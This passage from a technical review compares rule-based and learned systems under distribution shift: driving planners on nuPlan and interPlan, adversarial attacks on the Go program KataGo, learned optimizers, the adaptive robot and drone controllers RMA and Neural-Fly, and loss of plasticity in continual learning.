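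A good open-loop score is poor evidence that a planner can drive. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on both tests. They built a small network, PDM-Open, that receives only the centreline of its lane and the car's own recent motion. Although it has no information about other road users, it had the best open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86 out of 100. In the closed-loop tests, where it steered the car, it scored only 50–54. A planner that applied the IDM formula to its own car scored 38 in the open-loop test and 76–77 in the closed-loop tests.

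### How a rule-based planner won

The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, usually reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. It finds the lanes that lead along the route and takes their centreline.
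2. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction for eight seconds.
3. It applies IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: on the centreline and a metre to either side. This gives 15 candidate trajectories.
4. It simulates four seconds of each, using the same vehicle model and low-level controller as nuPlan.
5. It scores each one for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
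6. It picks the best, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison, PlanCNN, scored 72 and 73, slightly below plain IDM. The human driver's recorded path scored 94 with replayed traffic, so the benchmark left little room for improvement. No single step explains PDM-Closed's lead. It still scored 86 without the forecasts of other road users and 88 without the different target speeds.

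Dauner and colleagues also won the 2023 nuPlan competition, ahead of 24 other teams, with a hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned predictor. They added the predictor to raise the open-loop scores, which the competition also counted. It adjusted only the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's low-level controller ignores, so the hybrid drove exactly like PDM-Closed. When the researchers let a learned component adjust the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

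These results show that the learned planners coped badly with their own errors. Val14 contains ordinary driving from the same dataset as the training scenarios, so it doesn't test how either kind of planner copes with a change in the environment. The researchers took the results as evidence that rule-based planning generalises, contrary to a common argument for learned planners, but they acknowledge that they didn't test new towns or new types of scenario.

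### Rare situations

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tested this with a benchmark called interPlan. They edited nuPlan scenarios to create 80 rare or difficult ones, ten for each of eight types. Five types involve a construction zone, an accident, pedestrians stepping into the road, a parked vehicle the car must edge around, and a parked vehicle it must overtake through the oncoming lane. The other three require lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The planners received no extra training for any of these.

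The last column of the table is an average over the five types that don't require lane changes, calculated from the published scores.

| Planner | Kind | Val14 | interPlan | interPlan without lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 | 30 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | Rule-based | 75 | 31 | 17 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
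| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 |

Every planner scored much lower on interPlan than on Val14, although interPlan's scoring is also stricter, for example about getting stuck behind an obstacle. The rule-based planners scored highest, but their lead is partly misleading. Neither PDM-Closed nor IDM can change lanes, and neither ever reached the target lane in the lane-change scenarios. They still scored about 60 on those scenarios for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, which accounts for more than half of PDM-Closed's total. Without those scenarios, PDM-Closed still leads, but IDM falls behind two learned planners.

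In this test, the rule-based planners mostly failed by doing too little, while many of the learned planners failed by doing something dangerous. PDM-Closed stopped behind the accident and stayed there because none of its 15 candidate trajectories led around it. DTPP, which combines generated trajectories with a learned way of scoring them, changed lanes in time in one of these scenarios. Three other learned planners often caused collisions or left the road during lane changes. However, PDM-Closed also hit pedestrians that plain IDM avoided, because PDM-Closed checked only two seconds ahead.

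An engineer could have designed PDM-Closed to consider candidate paths in neighbouring lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that lane changes often led to collisions while the car was between lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. Leaving out these paths therefore made sense on nuPlan, but it was a handicap on interPlan. Hallgarten and colleagues tried having a language model choose the lane while PDM-Closed did the rest. This raised the score to 53 with one model but lowered it to 40 with another.

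### Learned planners in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since improved a lot. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), *CarPLAN* (2026) and *GRID-Planner* (2026) each present a new one. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tests textbook methods, including a lattice planner, which lays out a grid of possible paths along the route and picks the one with the lowest penalty. The next table combines scores from all four papers. Diffusion Planner is an earlier learned planner that the newer ones use as a baseline.

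| Planner | Kind | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | Test14-hard, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice planner | Rule-based | 90.0 | – | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| *CarPLAN* | Learned | 91.4 | 84.6 | – |
| *GRID-Planner* | Learned | – | 82.6 | 71.2 |
| *ExecDiffuser* | Learned | – | 87.1 | 74.6 |

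With replayed traffic, the best of these learned planners is within two points of PDM-Closed. With reactive traffic, Diffusion Planner and CarPLAN lose about seven points, while PDM-Closed loses less than one. This may be because vehicles following the IDM formula behave unlike the human drivers in the training data, or because PDM-Closed uses the same formula for its own car. *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this similarity may give IDM an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with a different simulation of reactive traffic, the ranking of the planners changed, most on the hard scenarios. A lead of a few points may therefore come from how the traffic is simulated.

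Test14-hard has the opposite bias. It consists of 272 scenarios on which the rule-based PDM planner did worst, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). This selection gives any other planner an advantage over PDM-Closed and also affects overall averages. ExecDiffuser averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests against 84.5 for PDM-Closed, but two of the six use Test14-hard. Nobody chose the scenarios to suit the lattice planner, which beat all the learned planners in the table on Test14-hard. Only a version of Diffusion Planner with an added refinement step did better.

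The highest scores now come from a planner trained without human demonstrations. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) describes a policy that learned by self-play, in which copies of a policy train against each other. It scored 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan, where PDM-Closed scored 42. Self-play probably exposes a planner to many more near misses and awkward positions than recordings of careful drivers do, which would fit the earlier finding that breadth of training matters in robots.

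The policy was trained on nuPlan's own maps, so neither test put it on unfamiliar roads. It could also drive on maps from four other datasets, scoring 0.36 to 0.71 out of 1 on a different benchmark. Scores on interPlan may not be comparable across papers. TerraTransfer++ gives 63.7 for the best earlier imitation planner, while in another paper from the same month, ExecDiffuser scored 38.4 and narrowly beat its strongest listed rival.

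### An opponent that leads a Go program astray

Self-play can also leave large gaps. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches per move, and it plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

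In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the adversary began to win.

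Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even when it used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour. The adversary was still a poor player. An amateur among the researchers beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level.

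In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The adversary won by letting KataGo surround a small group, then surrounding the resulting ring from outside and capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until just one move before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting where it started, so it counts the same empty points several times and rates the ring as very safe. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

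Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how each defended program did against either the original adversary or the ones it had trained against, and against a new adversary trained to beat it.

| Defence | Losses to known adversaries | Losses to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trains on ring positions (version of May 2023) | 0 of 400 games | 47% with 4,096 visits |
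| The same, with more training (December 2023) | None | 65% with 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of new adversaries and new training | A few per cent | 81% with 512 visits |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 2.5% with 512 visits | 78% with 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer then added the latest winning positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, playing with 65,536 visits.

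The defences did help, since the new adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, and another adversary, trained with about a quarter of that power, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

### What the Go results establish

Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them from self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem is that KataGo played only against a copy of itself, which has the same weakness and so won't exploit it. The vision transformer also failed, which makes it less likely that the original type of network caused the problem. This is strong evidence that a learned system can be far better than people on familiar positions but worse than a novice on unfamiliar ones.

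Unfamiliarity explains only part of these losses. The defended programs had seen many rings, but they had learned to handle those examples without learning the general idea. They still lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, which a human would treat as the same problem.

The adversary had a copy of KataGo to practise against and searched for its worst positions, so the win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary use. Most changes in an environment aren't chosen to exploit a system's weaknesses, so these results are more relevant to fraud or computer security than to, say, a change in the weather.

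These results also don't show that a hand-written program would be safer. Neither team attacked one, and a similar search might well find weaknesses in it. The little evidence available suggests that it would. Wang and colleagues had first trained a simpler adversary that tricked KataGo, when it played without search, into passing too early and ending the game while behind. They stopped this with a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But in some positions whoever moves next loses stones, so passing is the right choice. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and beat KataGo because the rule kept it from passing.

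Hand-written code has worked well for other weaknesses. KataGo's network had trouble with ladders, which are long forced sequences that beginners learn early. Its developer fixed this by adding code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. He could do this because he already knew about the problem, whereas nobody knew about the rings until the adversary found them.

### Learned optimizers and classical algorithms

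Numerical optimization offers a more direct comparison, because people wrote the classical algorithms. An optimizer looks for the inputs that give a function its lowest value, for example the wing shape with the least drag. A classical optimizer follows a fixed rule for choosing the next inputs to try. Developers can also train a program on practice problems to propose those inputs.

A toy example shows how such training can go wrong. Suppose an optimizer has to find the lowest point of a valley with height cx²/2, where c is the steepness. At each step it multiplies the slope, cx, by a step size and subtracts the result from x. If training included only valleys with c between 1 and 4, the best fixed step size is 0.4, which cuts the distance to the lowest point by at least 40% per step. In a valley with c = 10, the same step size overshoots and triples the distance at each step. A classical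 optimizer with a line search would detect the increase in height and halve the step size to 0.2, which leaves the height unchanged, and then to 0.1, which reaches the lowest point. Its advantage comes from checking each step, and developers could add the same check to a learned optimizer.

*Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, 2026) describes an earlier study by Ma and colleagues that tested several learned optimizers on problems unlike their training set. The learned optimizers failed, while classical algorithms held up. A program that had learned only to choose between optimizers also failed to transfer from one standard collection of functions to another. Its developers attributed this to the low similarity between the collections.

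Van der Schelling and colleagues respond with a hybrid in which an RL policy chooses which of four established optimizers to run and for how long, then chooses again based on progress so far. Each optimizer passes its best solution and a typical step size to the next, so the search doesn't start over. On one function with many small dips, the policy first used a broad random search to find the right region, then switched to L-BFGS, a classical method that descends quickly using a line search.

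After training on 100 functions, the policy reached more of the targets on 100 held-out functions from the same collections than any of the four optimizers alone, except with very small budgets. It also beat all four on a different collection, but on two others it did no better than switching between the same optimizers at random. Both approaches still came close to the best single optimizer on those two and did much better than random search. On simple bowl-shaped functions, the policy consistently chose L-BFGS, which was the best choice.

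Much of this robustness seems to come from the four optimizers. Where the policy's choices added nothing, these established methods still made progress, whereas a fully learned optimizer would have had no such methods to rely on. The learned policy helped where the best optimizer differed from one function to the next. The researchers had selected the training functions and the four optimizers together, out of 52, so that the choice of optimizer mattered as much as possible. Adding a fifth optimizer would require retraining the policy from scratch.

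### What a fixed test set can hide

All these benchmarks reward developers for fitting their systems to the test. PDM-Closed rates its candidates with a close copy of nuPlan's scoring function, which a car on a real road doesn't have. The lattice planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* uses its own criteria and scores 2.8 points less on Val14, which gives a rough idea of the advantage, though the two planners also differ in other ways. Developers of learned planners can tune to the test as well. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) notes that researchers typically use Val14 as a validation set, which normally means a set for choosing between versions of a program, and keep nuPlan's online benchmark for the final test. Several of the 2026 papers nevertheless present Val14 scores as main results, and these scores are probably somewhat too high for both kinds of planner.

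Benchmark designers also choose which changes to test and how much weight each gets. interPlan has 80 scenarios, each worth 1.25 points of the total, and 30 of them are lane changes, which put plain IDM ahead of every learned planner. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) built another set of 80 scenarios by applying eight templates to ten starting situations, aiming for dangerous situations from which a planner can still recover. Robotaxis already operate on public roads, where traffic doesn't follow such templates.

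A benchmark built by automatically picking out the scenarios where a planner fails would partly measure how planners cope with bugs in the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues looked at the 51 Val14 scenarios on which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation itself was faulty, for example because the car started outside the road, and in another eight the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles.

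The Go experiments suggest that a fixed test can greatly overstate robustness. In May 2023, KataGo lost none of 400 games against the original adversary, so it would have passed a benchmark that used only that adversary. An adversary that was allowed to keep learning then won almost half of its games against the same version of KataGo.

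## Experiments on learned systems that adjust after training

Most of the learned systems in the robot, driving and Go comparisons were frozen, so they could cope with a change only if their training had prepared them for it. To get around this limit, some researchers build systems that estimate a change while running and adjust within seconds, while others let a system keep training. The first approach has done better in experiments so far, mainly because developers can prepare and test the adjustment in advance.

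### A walking robot that estimates its load and grip

A four-legged robot should walk differently on ice than when carrying a heavy box, but it usually has no sensor for grip or load. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a 12 kg robot to infer such conditions from its own movements.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, RL trains a base policy with access to 17 numbers that a real robot would lack: three for the mass and position of the load, one for the strength of each of the 12 motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small network compresses them into eight numbers. The base policy receives these eight along with its last command, the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the body and which feet are touching the ground. It outputs a target angle for each joint.

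In the second stage, another network, called the adaptation module, learns to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently if the motor is weak or the foot slips. The right answers are available in simulation, so the module can learn by comparing its predictions with them.

During training, the researchers let the module's poor early estimates steer the simulated robot, so the data included many stumbles. If they had recorded only good walking, the data would have lacked the situations that the module's own errors cause. Driving planners that learn from recordings of human drivers have this problem.

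On the real robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the base policy uses the latest one. Both networks are frozen after training, but the robot's behaviour still adapts because the estimate changes. In one test, the robot had plastic wrapped around its feet and had to cross an oily plastic sheet. The estimate shifted soon after the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground was slippery. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of its attempts.

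Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, under slightly more varied conditions than in training. For example, the load could reach 7 kg instead of 6. Conditions also changed about once a second on average, instead of once every 2.5 seconds.

| Version | Success rate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true conditions | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
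| Policy trained with domain randomization, no estimate | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Policy that estimates the 17 original numbers | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Policy that refits its estimate to 40,000 steps of new data | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

Switching off the module lowers performance by 21 points, but this overstates the benefit of adapting, because the base policy had learned to rely on an estimate that it no longer received. The policy with domain randomization is a fairer comparison, since it learned to walk without such an estimate, and RMA outperforms it by 11 points. RMA is within three points of the version that is given the true conditions, so a better estimate could have helped very little.

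Estimating the real physical quantities works worse than estimating eight abstract numbers. Kumar and colleagues explain that different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's motion, which makes them impossible to tell apart. The robot doesn't need to tell them apart as long as they require the same action.

The last row of the table shows that slow adaptation can be worse than none. At 100 steps a second, 40,000 steps take almost seven minutes, and by then the conditions would have changed hundreds of times.

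The researchers also compared RMA on the real robot with the manufacturer's controller, which uses MPC. That controller failed on uneven foam, while RMA crossed it every time. The robot's advertised load is 5 kg. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kg, while with RMA it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, twice the largest load in RMA's training. The researchers ran only five trials per task, and only two when a controller failed badly, to avoid damaging the robot.

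Outdoors, the robot never fell on sand, mud or tall grass, and it got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its training had included no stairs. It sometimes fell after a sudden drop or when rocks blocked several legs at once. It had no camera and couldn't detect a step ahead from an estimate based on the last half-second of motion.

*Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method on a real six-legged robot. The robot's fixed policy infers the terrain from its last five observations, which cover about a tenth of a second of motion.

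### A drone that updates twelve coefficients

The RMA experiments mostly compared RMA with other learned policies. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared a learned system with classical adaptive controllers on a real drone. Neural-Fly is a hybrid that combines a learned model of the wind's effects with a controller that engineers designed.

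The wind's force on a drone depends on the wind and on how the drone is moving. Neural-Fly treats these separately:

force ≈ φ(motion) × a(wind)

Here φ is a neural network that the researchers trained beforehand and then froze, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that the drone updates 50 times a second. As a simplified example with one direction and two coefficients, suppose the force in newtons is a₁ + a₂v, where v is the drone's speed in metres per second. If the drone measures a force of −4 at v = 1 and −5 at v = 2, then a₁ is −3 and a₂ is −1. It can then predict a force of −6 at v = 3 before it has flown at that speed in this wind.

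The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds between 0 and 6.1 metres per second. Because a drone leans into the wind, the network could have learned to recognise each training wind from the drone's tilt, which would have made it less useful in other winds. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's output, and trained φ to make this prediction as hard as possible. This moved the information about the wind into the coefficients.

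The rule that updates the coefficients responds to errors in the predicted force and in position. It also pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, which is the leakage repair from adaptive control theory. The researchers prove that the position error shrinks exponentially to a limit that depends on how well φ can describe the wind's effects, how noisy the measurements are, how fast the wind changes and how strong the leakage is. The proof doesn't require disturbing the drone on purpose. But it assumes that the commanded force acts at once, whereas the real drone first has to tilt, and computing and communication alone take 15–30 milliseconds. Delays of this kind caused the failures in the Rohrs counterexample, so the theorem offers less protection than it seems to.

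In the main test, the drone flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its average position error in centimetres. The two classical adaptive controllers, INDI and L1, directly estimate any force missing from their model of the drone, without modelling how that force depends on the drone's motion.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
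| Non-adaptive feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's update rule without the learned model | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including those in the last three columns, which are outside its training range (the varying wind only reaches the edge of that range). The version without the learned model did about as well as the classical controllers, so the learned model probably explains the lead. A learned model trained on a drone about half as heavy also worked on this one.

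Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrinks as wind conditions differ more from those in training. Without wind, Neural-Fly's error is 54% smaller than INDI's, but at 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest wind in training, it is only 14% smaller. Over the same range, Neural-Fly's error triples while INDI's grows by 60%. INDI is therefore more consistent, although Neural-Fly has the smaller error at every wind speed tested.

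The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to INDI. In earlier work, engineers using INDI achieved errors of 6.6 cm on much faster flights, with 500 control updates a second and optical sensors on the motors. O'Connell and colleagues ran all the controllers at 50 updates a second on ordinary hardware. Their result therefore shows that a learned model helps on a cheap drone, but its advantage could be smaller on a better-equipped one.

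### Recovery from faults

Wind and load vary all the time, so developers know to prepare for them. Faults are harder to prepare for because there are so many kinds. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults that appear only after training by keeping the RL policy frozen and adding a correction to its commands.

Before deployment, researchers record how the healthy robot's joints move. During use, the controller compares each joint's movement with the recording at the same point in the stride and learns a correction from the difference. A regulator strengthens the correction only while the robot's average reward stays well below its best, and otherwise lets it fade. The controller also has a dead zone and limits on the size of the correction, both familiar from adaptive control.

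The table shows average scores, in thousands of points, for three simulated robots with moderate faults. The third column shows scores for a policy trained with varied faults, and the fourth for a policy that also estimates the robot's condition while it runs, somewhat like RMA.

| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Trained with faults | Estimates the condition | Frozen policy plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
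| Two-legged runner, weak motors | 3.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Two-legged runner, stiff joints | 5.1 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Two-legged runner, high friction | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Four-legged ant, weak motors | 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Four-legged ant, stiff joints | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Four-legged ant, high friction | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8.2 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
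| Humanoid, stiff joints | 10.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 11.1 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 19.8 |

The correction beat both the plain frozen policy and training with faults in all nine cases, but some of its leads over training with faults are small compared with the variation between runs. For the humanoid with weak motors, for instance, scores typically varied by about 6,000 points from run to run, so 30 runs aren't enough to be sure of a difference of 2,400.

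The policy that estimates the robot's condition had the best score in two cases and did worse than the plain frozen policy in the other seven, which is a reason not to generalise from RMA's success. The result also fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that estimating the actual physical quantities made a policy do badly, though the two groups used different robots and training.

In another test, Jayasinghe and colleagues let a robot run normally, then introduced a structural fault unlike any in training. The policies that had been trained with faults collapsed, while the corrected policy regained a substantial part of its performance.

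All the evidence comes from simulation, and the method needs a running measure of reward, which a robot in a warehouse may not have. The method aims to restore the healthy robot's gait, but a badly damaged robot may be unable to walk that way, and the reported benefit declines as faults become more severe. The researchers can guarantee that the correction stays below a fixed size but not that the robot stays stable, and even a small push at the wrong moment can topple a walking robot.

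Performance outside the training range thus seems to depend on the kind of change. Neural-Fly and RMA got worse gradually when a familiar condition became more extreme, as with stronger wind or a heavier load. Policies trained for other faults failed under an unfamiliar one. The controller that handled the unfamiliar fault did not rely on any assumption about which fault would occur, but it did rely on the assumption that the old way of moving was still a good one.

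### Forgetting old tasks

A continual learner could in principle deal with changes that nobody prepared for, because training can alter any part of its behaviour. This freedom causes two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data ruins performance on old data.

A model with two weights can illustrate how training on new data makes predictions on old data worse. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It correctly predicts 2 for an old example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. A new example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the right answer is 3. Training on this example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the prediction when x₂ = 0. The model now predicts 4 for the old example instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both examples, but the new example gives no information about w₂.

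The obvious remedy is to keep some old data and train on a mix of old and new. This works as long as the old answers are still right.

### Losing the ability to learn

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes this from forgetting, which erases old knowledge.

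Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks. A network might have to tell cats from houses in one task and stop signs from school buses in the next. After training the network on each pair, they tested it on new pictures of the same pair. The score excluded earlier pairs, so forgetting them could not lower it, and the tasks did not get harder on average.

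The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about the level of a linear network or below, where a linear network is one that can only weight and add its inputs. This happened with many network designs and settings, though the decline began later in some than in others.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The network began with five categories and received five more at a time while still training on the old ones. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same categories. At first, earlier training helped the experienced network do better than the new one. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

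Dohare and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk forwards quickly and efficiently. They changed the floor's friction every 2 million time steps. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one.

PPO still failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An RL system's training data change whenever its behaviour changes, even in a constant environment. Continued training can therefore be a risk for a continual learner even when its environment doesn't change.

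### Why it happens and what prevents it

Dohare and colleagues found that many units (the small computing elements that make up each layer) in the failing networks had become inactive or duplicated each other. A common type of unit illustrates why inactive units stay inactive. It outputs its weighted input plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose the input is between 0 and 1, the weight is 2 and training has pushed the constant down to −5. The output is then always zero, and a small change in the weight doesn't affect it, so ordinary training leaves the unit as it is.

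Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of the less-used units to random starting values throughout training. This prevented the decline in the picture tasks. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt to new friction. The penalty was necessary in practice because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

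The researchers' results only partly support their conclusion that lasting deep learning needs a random component. With a penalty on large weights and no random resets, a network kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. The same penalty worked less well in the ant with constant friction, where it kept the weights so small that the ant couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Resets look like the most reliable remedy they tested, but this doesn't prove that nothing else could work.

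Later papers have confirmed the problem and proposed different explanations. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* argues that early tasks drive a network into regions that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, can't leave. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they never become different. A random reset separates them at once, which may explain why resets help.

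*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) looks at how the weights grow. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so a network with large weights effectively learns more slowly. The paper reports that raising this effective learning rate again restores some of the good conditions of early training. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to how the network's error responds to changes in its weights. At the start of a new task, the error curves in very few directions, which makes it hard for gradient descent to reduce it. The paper's remedy matches or beats earlier ones on several benchmarks, but the paper also states that researchers disagree on the cause.

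These explanations may well describe different aspects of the same failure, since inactive units, for example, also make the error flat in many directions. The disagreement matters to developers because a remedy that works on one benchmark may not suit another network.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the largest networks and to ordinary change. Dohare and colleagues switched tasks abruptly, and they used fairly small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) address these questions.

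### One shift at a time in a grid world

Loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks. Wibowo and colleagues instead tested how well a continual learner recovers from a single change, and whether recovery depends on what changes. They used the grid world from the first section, where an agent has to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and sees only the cells around it. The agent trains for 400 episodes, and after episode 250 the researchers change one part of the task while training continues.

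They tested three standard RL algorithms. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent experience. Just before the change, DQN succeeded in 96% of its episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. Each entry in the table gives the lowest success rate after the change, followed by the rate at episode 400.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
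| The agent starts on the right edge instead of the bottom edge | 29% → 48% | 58% → 81% | 33% → 62% |
| The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 17% → 61% | 33% → 65% | 54% → 90% |
| The obstacles move | 66% → 91% | 41% → 44% | 29% → 40% |
| Each step costs more, and hitting an obstacle costs less | 46% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 50% → 62% |
| Rounding affects the values that the agent uses to choose actions | 72% → 77% | 76% → 78% | 75% → 83% |

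Training did not reliably restore performance within 150 episodes. In 12 of the 15 cases, the agent finished more than a percentage point below its level before the change. PPO finished above its old level in two cases, but it had still been improving when the change came. In every case, comparison runs without a change did better on average.

Before the changes, DQN was 22 points ahead of PPO, but averaged over the five changes, all three algorithms finished at 66–69%. Performance in a steady environment was therefore a poor guide to how well an algorithm would recover. Each case had only five runs, so a repeat could easily change the order of the algorithms in any one row.

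Wibowo and colleagues report each success rate as an average over the last 50 episodes, which makes the drops look smaller and later than they were. A single failure lowers the rate by at most two percentage points. In the first episode after its starting position changed, DQN's average rate across the five runs fell by exactly two points. DQN must therefore have failed that episode in every run, although the graph shows only a slight dip.

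The experiment also lacks a frozen copy of each agent for comparison. DQN's success rate rose from 17% to 61% after its view shifted, which strongly suggests that training helped. Where the rise was small, as with A2C and the moving obstacles, a frozen agent might have done just as well.

### The risks of changing a system in service

A system in use sometimes has to recover quickly. RMA needs half a second of motion to update its estimate, but the ant had 2 million steps to adapt to each new floor. A real robot taking 20 steps a second would need almost 28 hours for that many, and would walk badly for much of that time. A continual learner therefore needs another safeguard while it adapts to a sudden change, such as a cautious backup controller.

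Bad data are also more dangerous to a system that trains on them. If a joint sensor gives false readings for an hour before a technician repairs it, RMA's estimate will be wrong during that hour, but half a second after the repair its memory will contain only correct readings. A continual learner will have fitted its parameters to the false readings, and the resulting errors will remain until further training removes them. Developers can reduce this risk by checking data before training on them, but an unusual reading may come from either a fault or a change that the system needs to learn about.

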